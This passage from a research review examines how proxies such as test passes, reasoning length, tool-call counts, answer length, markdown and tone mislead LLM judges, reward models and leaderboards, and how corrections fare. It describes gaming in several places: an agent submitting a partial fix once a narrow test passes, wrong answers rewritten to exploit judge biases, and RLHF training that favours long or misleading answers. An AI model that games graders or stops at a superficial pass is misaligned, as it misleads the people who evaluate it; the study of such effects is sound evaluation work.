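Guo and colleagues read the cases where a valid test had apparently done harm and found that the test often covered only part of the problem. In one case, Django displayed Chinese characters as escape codes both in an editable form and on a read-only page, but the generated test checked only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch without fixing the read-only page. Tests that would fail even on a correct fix can also do harm, because an agent that keeps editing until such a test passes may move away from the right answer.

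Guo and colleagues then built SWE-Doctor, an agent that uses tests mainly to investigate the bug. It writes a test for each behaviour that the bug report requires and runs the tests under a debugger, which pauses a program and shows the values inside it. It records where the fault seems to be and passes these notes to mini-SWE-agent. Averaged over five models, SWE-Doctor solved 75.7% of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent alone, and 59.4% of 107 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 50.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, it cost $0.43 per task, compared with $0.23 for mini-SWE-agent alone.

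They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered, using 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks and a smaller model. The full system solved 28 tasks and the plain agent 22. The full system's total fell to 23 or 24 when a single test from one of the specialised generators replaced the set of tests, and to 24 when the debugger was removed. These results fit the explanation that one test covers too little and that a pass or fail alone gives too little information about the bug, but a difference of four tasks in 50 is weak evidence.

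The results from TestPrune and SWE-Doctor are compatible. TestPrune's tests came from the project's developers, so they gave the agent information about the code that it might not have worked out itself. The specialised generators had only the bug report and the code, which GPT-5.4 could also read, and their tests replaced one that it was already writing. The models may matter too. TestPrune's agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and a stronger model may need less help finding the project's relevant tests.

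Good tests can also help after the agent has finished writing code. Agentless, a system that writes 40 candidate patches for each bug, uses tests to choose one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 254 SWE-bench Verified tasks using its own tests and 278 using TestPrune's selection and extra reproduction tests. The candidate patches were the same, so the whole gain came from choosing better among them.

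### Longer and shorter reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People may take a long chain as a sign of care for two different reasons. They may believe that a model answers more questions correctly when it has a larger reasoning budget, or that, of two answers to the same question, the one with the longer chain is more likely to be right.

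Removing a token limit can raise a model's accuracy even when its longer attempts are less likely to be correct. Suppose a model attempts a question 100 times with a limit of 2,000 tokens. It finishes 30 attempts, all of them correct, and reaches the limit before finishing the other 70. Without the limit, it finishes those too and gets 35 of them right. Its accuracy rises from 30% to 65%, even though only half of the longer attempts are correct, compared with all of the shorter ones.

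In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested both claims on the same tasks. To test the first, they asked models for different amounts of reasoning and measured accuracy at each level. To test the second, they let the models decide how much to reason, drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

The two methods gave conflicting results on logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who has which job, house or pet. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 for more reasoning, its accuracy rose, fell, and then recovered to end higher than it began. But when the model chose its own length, its longer answers to a puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones. In the shortest chains, the model worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest it often tried every possible arrangement and kept doubting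 its earlier deductions.

DeepSeek R1 showed a similar pattern on a trivial counting task. The task was to count items, such as an apple and an orange, when the question also included irrelevant statements about, for example, probability. With five such statements, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. Asking it for more reasoning did not lower its accuracy by a comparable amount.

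A larger reasoning budget can also directly reduce accuracy. On the same counting task, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% accurate when Gema and colleagues asked for a lot of it. In its written reasoning, the model tried to use every fact in the question, including the irrelevant ones. In another task, which involved predicting students' grades from their habits, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress when it reasoned more. Showing it examples of other students with their real grades largely corrected this.

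Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make long reasoning fail, so the results don't show how often it fails in normal use. They found that accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as reasoning grew longer. Their results do show that more reasoning doesn't guarantee a better answer, even on easy tasks.

The second claim, that the longer of two answers is more likely to be right, did badly on hard questions too. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) took questions from three mathematics competitions and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and had four models answer each one 20 times. They then compared the answer that had the shortest reasoning chain, the one that had the longest, and one picked at random.

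| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The table gives accuracy on the mathematics questions. With the four benchmarks counted separately, the longest chain did worse than a random one in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and the shortest chain did better than a random one in 12. The evidence against very long chains is therefore stronger than the evidence for very short ones, though each competition had only 30 questions.

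Length also rises with difficulty, as step counts do in agent logs. Hassid and colleagues divided the mathematics questions into three equal groups by how often a model solved them. R1-32B averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest group and 15,700 on the hardest. On the middle group, its correct answers averaged 10,900 tokens and its wrong ones 17,300. But on the hardest science questions, three of the four models used slightly more tokens for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the fourth used the same number for both.

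Selecting for short length passes a mild version of the optimisation test. Hassid and colleagues ran several attempts at once, stopped them all when the first three had finished, and took a majority vote among those three. For the same amount of reasoning, this did better than a majority vote among all the attempts. Results from choosing the single shortest chain also kept improving as the number of attempts rose to ten, except for a small decline with QwQ-32B. But none of these models had learned to write short chains in order to be selected, and a model trained to do that could learn to skip reasoning it needs.

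In a small experiment, Hassid and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning chains from QwQ-32B, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten chains for each question. Accuracy on 90 mathematics questions was 57.9% after training on the shortest chains, 56.0% on the longest and 56.3% on the random ones. Training on short chains did not visibly reduce accuracy, but a gain of less than two points is small for that number of questions. The model trained on the shortest chains also wrote chains only 6% shorter than the model trained on random ones, so the experiment was a weak test of what happens when training favours brevity.

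None of the comparisons between short and long answers shows that length itself makes an answer wrong. A more plausible explanation is that an early mistake leads to both the wrong answer and the extra length. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), most incorrect chains went wrong early, and most of their extra length came afterwards, in reasoning that looked sensible but built on the initial mistake. Cutting such a chain short would use fewer tokens but wouldn't correct the answer.

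Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, came closer to isolating length. They sampled many answers by the same model to the same question and looked for pairs that followed the same plan, where one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, after the researchers had hidden the numbers. They then computed

Δ = accuracy of the longer answers − accuracy of the shorter answers.

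Without this matching, longer chains looked harmful. For one version of Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. With the plan held fixed, the difference almost disappeared, and Δ was −0.5 percentage points for 13 reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It was +1.9 points for a family of models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Some models without special training in reasoning also gained up to 7.9 points on easier word problems.

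Models often write long chains when they give up on their first plan and try another, and requiring matched chains to share a plan excludes many of these cases. Spending more words on one plan doesn't help most reasoning models, as measured by Δ, but Δ doesn't measure whether they benefit from having room for a second plan when the first one fails.

The content of the extra words seems to matter more than their number. In the pairs where only one answer was right, Wang and Reid labelled the additional text without knowing which answer that was. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer answer was right, but checking the work often was. In a separate experiment, they padded short chains with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padded chains did about as well as the short ones, so length alone fails the intervention test in this setting. Chains of similar length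 that spelled out the reasoning more fully did 2 to 25 points better.

Fixed rules about length also transfer poorly between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides each model's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell by only about 27 points, and its longest answers were not the least accurate group. The groups mix easy and hard problems, so these results don't isolate the effect of length on accuracy. Still, a rule that flags suspicious answers by length would be much less useful for QwQ-32B than for DeepSeek-R1.

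The choice of cut-off matters a great deal, even for a single set of problems. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a cut-off at 12,000 words did better than no limit on competition problems from two different years. Much lower cut-offs made results much worse because they also removed long chains of reasoning that were making progress.

### Limits on tool calls

A limit on tool calls caps how many an agent can make, but raising the limit doesn't force the agent to make more. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the limit for a web-search agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested the agent on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online, and applied the limit separately to searches and to opening web pages.

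The agent answered 10.3% of the questions correctly with a limit of 10 searches, 10.5% with a limit of 30, 12.4% with 50 and 12.6% with 100. The average number of searches it made rose from 7.9 to 13.8 when the limit was raised from 10 to 30, but only to 14.2 when the limit was 100. It usually stopped because it had settled on an answer or got stuck.

The small gain from raising the limit from 30 to 50 probably came from a minority of questions, because a higher limit could help only where the agent would have kept searching past the lower one. The agent hit the limit on 9.2% of questions when it was 30 and on 0.8% when it was 50. The gain is also uncertain, since repeated runs of the same agent varied by about one percentage point.

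With a limit of 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 29.9 searches per question and answered 10.0% correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.2 searches and answered 12.6% correctly. Ranking the two agents by number of searches would therefore put the less accurate one first.

Liu, Wang and colleagues then told the agent after each call how many calls it had used and how many remained. With a limit of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of questions correctly with an average of 8.5 searches, about as well as it had done with 14.2 searches and no such information. They also sent the agent back to work whenever it proposed an answer, telling it that it still had calls left. This improved accuracy at first, but the gains levelled off.

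Extra calls helped more when the agent had a plan for using them. Liu, Wang and colleagues built a system, BATS, that plans its searches, checks each proposed answer against every clue in the question, and starts again if the answer fails. With a call limit of 100, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, about twice as many as the ordinary agent. It reached 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, so the further attempts added about six points. Removing the checking step from this early-stopping version lowered its score to 15.4%. BATS also did better than a majority vote over several runs of the ordinary agent with the same total number of calls.

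In customer service, the gains from a higher limit stopped even sooner. On the 114 retail tasks of τ²-Bench, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 47.8% of the time with a limit of 10 calls and 59.0% with a limit of 30. Raising the limit to 50 made no difference, because the agent averaged 6.6 calls and was already stopping before it reached the limit.

In the coding tests, by contrast, the limits were low enough to interrupt many runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with and without telling it how many calls it had left.

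| Limit | Agent knew how many calls remained | Average calls made | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 46.0 | 36.8% |
| 60 | No | 50.7 | 53.2% |
| 70 | No | 53.6 | 63.0% |
| 50 | Yes | 45.7 | 55.4% |
| 70 | Yes | 55.1 | 70.0% |

Raising the limit from 50 to 70 calls added 26 percentage points to the success rate, although the average number of calls rose by fewer than eight. A coding agent has to read the code, edit it and submit the result, so one that runs out of calls before submitting probably gets no credit for its earlier work. The second increase of ten calls added less than the first, but the success rate was still rising at the highest limit, so these results don't show where the gains would stop.

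In the two rows with a limit of 50, the agents made almost the same number of calls, but the one that knew its limit solved 18.6 percentage points more tasks. It probably left itself enough calls to finish.

These results also bear on Majgaonkar and colleagues' suggestion to stop long coding runs early. For an agent that doesn't know the limit, lowering the limit from 70 calls to 50 would cut calls by 14% but lose 131 of the 315 solved tasks. A team that wants to impose such a limit should at least tell the agent about it, and should measure how many fewer tasks the agent solves before deciding that the long runs were a waste.

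## Experiments that change only how an answer looks

Padding did not make Wang and Reid's models more accurate, but graders may still score padded answers higher. In the manipulation test, researchers take answers they already know to be right or wrong and change only the length, formatting or tone, as Advani did with agents' closing messages.

The change in appearance must not alter the answer's substance, which is hard to guarantee. Padding can make the main point of a clear answer harder to find, and a model asked to sound more assertive may add new claims.

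### How to measure length bias

The usual measure needs pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. The judge picks one answer from each pair, and

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

A judge that always picks the longer answer is right every time in the first group and wrong every time in the second, so its length bias is 100 percentage points. A judge that ignores length should score about 0 if the two groups are equally hard. Overall accuracy can hide the bias. If the longer answer is better in 80% of the pairs, the judge that always picks it is 80% accurate.

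Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, used this measure on models that judge answers to questions about images. They also computed the same difference for informativeness, meaning how much an answer adds to a minimal reply through facts, context or explanation. To label the pairs, they asked GPT-4o which answer was more informative, without showing it the image.

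On one set of human-labelled pairs, GPT-4o as a judge had a length bias of 32.9 points and an informativeness bias of 59.0. It agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the pairs where they preferred the less informative one. These latter pairs made up 32% of the set, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4%. With equal numbers of both kinds, its accuracy would be (85.3 + 26.3)/2 = 55.8%. When Zou and colleagues rebalanced the set this way, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, slightly better than guessing.

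The judges could often have gotten these pairs right. When Zou and colleagues asked them the original question directly, the judges often gave the answer that people had preferred, but then picked the other one when judging. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point, so it was probably judging mostly from the text. Length was not the main cause, since GPT-4o's informativeness bias was still 44.6 points among pairs of nearly equal length.

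However, this study sorted existing pairs and did not rewrite any answers. The pairs where people preferred the plainer answer may be harder to judge for other reasons, such as a subtle error in the detailed answer. The measure also depends on the human labels being unbiased. If the annotators sometimes chose an answer because it was long, a judge that did the same would be scored as correct.

Questions with a definite answer avoid the problem with human labels. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, built some of their pairs from a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", and a long, well-organised wrong solution written by a strong model. A judge that prefers the second is wrong. They report that small judge models often show a clear length bias and that larger commercial models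 also have some such weaknesses.

### Padding the better answer and the worse one

Rewriting the answers gives stronger evidence. In recent experiments, the bias is often in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A language model rewrote solutions to be at least two to three times as long while keeping the same final answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one.

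| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

Only DeBERTa, an older model, did better when the correct solution was verbose. The other four did worse, which is also an error because the longer solution was just as correct.

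LLM judges seem to have changed in the same direction. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares two judges from 2024 or earlier with five from 2026. It uses 500 mathematics and science questions from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases. Each question comes with two answers that both reach the correct result, but one is clearer and more coherent. GPT-4-Turbo padded either the clearer answer or the less clear one, and the judges were told to ignore length. Accuracy here means choosing the clearer answer.

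| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

Padding an answer helped it when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge but hurt it with all five 2026 judges. Random variation explains little of this, since GPT-6.1 Sol changed 20% of its verdicts when the better answer was padded, but about 1% when Lukassen and colleagues resent the original prompt.

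CALM padded only the worse answer. A judge's bias against padding can't cause a mistake on that test, because it favors the better answer. The bias can cause mistakes only when the better answer is padded, so the 2026 judges, which look immune to length on CALM's test, could still have it.

Some of these changed verdicts may be reasonable. Both answers were correct, so the better one's only advantage was clarity, which padding may have removed. The experiment is good evidence that current judges no longer favor padded answers, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to penalize padding.

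Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate filler from useful length. In 50 pairs, one answer was the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length with no new facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. In the expanded pairs, the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's score is a difference of only six verdicts out of 50, so Claude could easily be neutral.

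On the cut pairs, all five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o therefore favored longer answers only when the extra text added content, as a good judge should. The two Gemini models and Llama also favored longer answers when the extra text was filler.

Answers in ordinary use seldom differ as much as these. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four LLM judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The researchers then set a target of 10% of the article's length and sent each draft back to the model with its word count until the length was close to the target. After this change, the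 longer summary won 57% of the time.

Part of that fall could reflect real differences in quality, because a slightly longer summary can include another finding from the article, and redrafting changed the content as well as the length. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings to check this. Even so, ranking summarising models with such judges without controlling length partly measures how well each model keeps to a word limit. Only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts came within 10% of the target, compared with 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's.

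*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with human evaluators on spoken conversations and found length bias in the LLM judges there too.

### Bold text, headings and lists

Formatting is easier to change without altering the content. Soumik gave the same five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. The share of verdicts favoring markdown minus the share favoring prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. For every judge, this difference was larger than the effect of swapping the order of the answers, which was at most 0.04.

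Readers might find a formatted answer easier to use, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 60 human judgements, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 70%, which is far below 97% but may be close to 73%.

Telling the judges to reason step by step before deciding reduced the preference without removing it. It fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

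### Hedged, assertive and emotional wording

LLM judges have tended to mark down answers that express uncertainty, even though users have good reason to want a model to say when it is unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges on answers containing epistemic markers, which are phrases that express certainty or doubt. All of the judges, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers with these markers. They tended to mark down expressions of certainty less severely than expressions of doubt, but the safest style with these judges was to state the answer without either. A model that flags its doubts could therefore lose to one that is right equally often but never mentions them.

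Assertive wording affects people as well. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness made answers seem to contain fewer factual errors than they did. Reward models trained on such judgements can learn the same bias.

Models wrote those answers from scratch, so more than the tone may have changed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a tighter design for explanations. The study swapped in words such as "might" or "definitely" at random, regardless of whether the explanation contained an error, and checked that the edits did not change other surface features such as length. Any difference in trust between the versions should then come from the tone.

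Emotional wording had the largest effect in Lukassen and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to 150 of the questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had the emotional tone, the median accuracy of the five 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 18%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell only from 87% to 71%.

It is hard to know how much of this is bias. An angry or fearful explanation of a sum is probably less clear, and the better answer was better because it was clearer. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, as one would expect if some had damaged the answer. Human ratings of the same rewrites could settle the question, but Lukassen and colleagues did not collect any.

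They also added invented citations, using other questions that already had a preferred answer, chosen by people or given by the dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the answer with the citation, but the 2026 judges tended to reject it. Their median accuracy was 67% without citations, 89% with one on the worse answer and 31% with one on the better answer. Because the judges often rejected whichever answer had the citation, testing citations only on the worse answer would make it look as if fake citations improve accuracy. Rejecting an answer for a fake citation may be sensible, but the experiment did not include real citations.

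Presentation probably matters most when two answers are close in quality. Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of a written verdict. Across most of the tests, the added cue changed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts.

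### Making wrong answers look better

In many of these pairs both answers were correct, so a judge swayed by presentation did limited harm. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used pairs in which one answer was objectively wrong and had a language model rewrite the wrong answer to exploit a suspected bias, such as a preference for novel information. The rewrites raised the error rates of seven small open judges by an average of 6.9 points overall and 11.1 points on mathematics.

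Those averages overstate the effect of a typical rewrite. Lai and colleagues kept only the biases that raised a judge's error rate on a test set, then reported the average increase on the same test set. Some of those biases will have passed by luck. The results still show that someone who searches for effective rewrites can find them.

An explanation can also make judges more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question and one proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They varied the explanation but kept the answer the same. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong.

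| | No explanation | Plain justification | Chain of thought | Deliberate persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly moved. It was 58.3% without explanations and between 56.4% and 56.7% with them, because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. To describe this, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells right from wrong (d′) from how strict it is (c). If W is the share of wrong answers rejected, R the share of correct answers rejected, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

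d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)].

Based on the averages in the table, a plain justification raises d′ only from about 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84, meaning that judges become more lenient. Cai and colleagues calculated both quantities for each judge first and found a statistically significant change in c but not in d′.

A more lenient judge inflates measured success rates. If a model answers half of its questions correctly, then going by the table, these judges would on average accept 67% of its answers without explanations and 79% with plain justifications. The model could gain 12 percentage points on a leaderboard by adding a paragraph to each answer.

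An explanation made judges more lenient only if it supported the answer. Generic text that could accompany any answer made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques worked no better than a plain justification. The effect varied a lot between judges. When wrong answers came with an explanation, the open models' rejection rate fell by about 20 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of them.

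In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found something similar in people. Participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Explanations whose wording matched the model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording can therefore help readers judge an answer, provided it is tied to a measure of how likely the answer is to be right.

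### Correcting scores for length and style

If judges favour long answers, one response is to estimate how much of a model's score comes from length and subtract it. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on a fixed set of prompts, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic model to these verdicts. For model m, baseline b and prompt x,

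P(m wins) = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ].

Here σ converts any number into a probability. The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φₘ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer ten times too long gains little over one five times too long. The third term allows for prompts that suit one model better than the other. The corrected score is the average predicted probability over all prompts, with the length term set to zero.

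For example, suppose the quality term for a wordy model is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the prompt term is zero. The model wins with probability σ(0.8) = 69%, and its corrected win rate is σ(0.2) = 55%.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be more concise or more verbose, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Closer agreement with human votes doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with correctness, since length and formatting may sway voters too.

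Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, therefore applied a similar correction to Chatbot Arena itself. The site's rankings use a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds the differences in length and in markdown features:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f · Δf).

Each Δf is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and γ_f is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The corrected ranking uses only the model strengths. In July 2026 the site, by then called LMArena, had rankings with and without style control.

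The correction can change the order of a leaderboard. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. The site applies style control by default. On its live leaderboard in July 2026, turning style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

Their analysis of about 137,000 French votes also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of individual features. In a statistical model with only formatting features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19.0% higher odds of winning. Once the researchers added length and measures of language, the figure fell to 11.0%, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds. Long answers tend to have more bold text and lists, so each estimate depends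 on which other features are in the model.

The main objection to all these corrections is that some added length is useful. In the AlpacaEval example, suppose half of the 0.6 from length came from details that answered the question better. A fair score would then be σ(0.5) = 62%, so the corrected score of 55% would be seven points too low. We can't tell from the verdicts alone what share of the length effect came from useful detail, because filler also counts as length.

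Some of the French results fit this objection. Extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones, as expected if short answers left out things people wanted. Code blocks were associated with winning on programming requests and losing on writing tasks, although the keyword rules used to classify requests were unvalidated. Other results suggest that appearance itself influenced votes. In the full model, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange and 3.1% after several, perhaps because they had read more closely by then. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

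Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven capability benchmarks. Controlling for style didn't bring the rankings closer to the benchmarks, which it should have done if style were mostly a distraction. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after also controlling for length and language. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though none of the differences was statistically clear. These benchmarks test skills that many French users may not have been asking for, so the lower correlations don't prove that the correction made the ranking worse.

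The corrections depend on different assumptions. The AlpacaEval method assumes that a model could match the baseline's length without losing anything of value. Style control assumes the same about formatting, and also that a given feature affects every vote equally. The results for code blocks make this second assumption doubtful. A fixed word limit, as in Zarei and colleagues' summaries, needs no statistical model but assumes that the limit suits the task.

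Removing a reward model's sensitivity to length can also show that it relied on little else. *One Bias After Another* removed this sensitivity from its five reward models. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy then rose from 56.2% to 75.5% on verbose correct solutions and stayed at about 82% on concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6% on the verbose ones and was 45.8% on the concise ones after the removal, both worse than guessing.

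Another approach is to make the judge check the content. Zou and colleagues had each judge first correct both answers against the image and merge the corrections into a reference, then compare the original answers with that reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3% on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, and from 85.3% to 90.1% on the others. Subtracting a bonus for detail would probably have raised accuracy on the first group and lowered it on the second. Even with the reference, GPT-4o was wrong on more than half of the first group.

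## What happens when the stand-in is rewarded

Corrections such as length-controlled scoring apply to answers that a model has already written. When developers train a model on a score, its answers change too, and a feature that tracked quality in the old answers may not track it in the new ones. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) apply the law to human approval, which they expect to become a less accurate guide to quality once developers train a model to win it.

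A reward model that is usually right can still favor wrong answers when it is used in training. Suppose it gives a correct answer 1 point more than a wrong one and adds half a point for every 100 words. If the answers in a collection differ in length by at most 150 words, length adds an advantage of at most 0.75 points, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. But a model in training can write answers outside that range. A wrong answer that is 300 words longer than a correct one gets 1.5 points more for length and 1 point less for correctness, so it scores half a point higher.

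Training then magnifies this small lead. Developers usually reward a high score R but penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point π₀, with a strength β. The model that does best on this objective gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

With β = 0.1, an extra half point of reward multiplies the odds of the long wrong answer against the short correct one by e⁵, or about 148. If the starting model wrote the long wrong answer once for every 100 short correct ones, the trained model would write it about three times for every two short correct ones.

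### From preference data to longer answers

Length was the first feature that researchers traced through this whole process. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to score well on a reward model. They trained reward models on three collections of paired answers: WebGPT, which has human ratings of answers to general questions; Stack, which has technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which has conversations with machine-generated preferences.

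| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

A mild length imbalance in the preferences became a strong correlation between length and reward in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most preference pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

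The researchers calculated the last row by sorting answers into length bands of 20 tokens and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so the 2% figure is unreliable. A version that stayed closer to the starting model gave 15%, which still means that length accounts for most of the gain.

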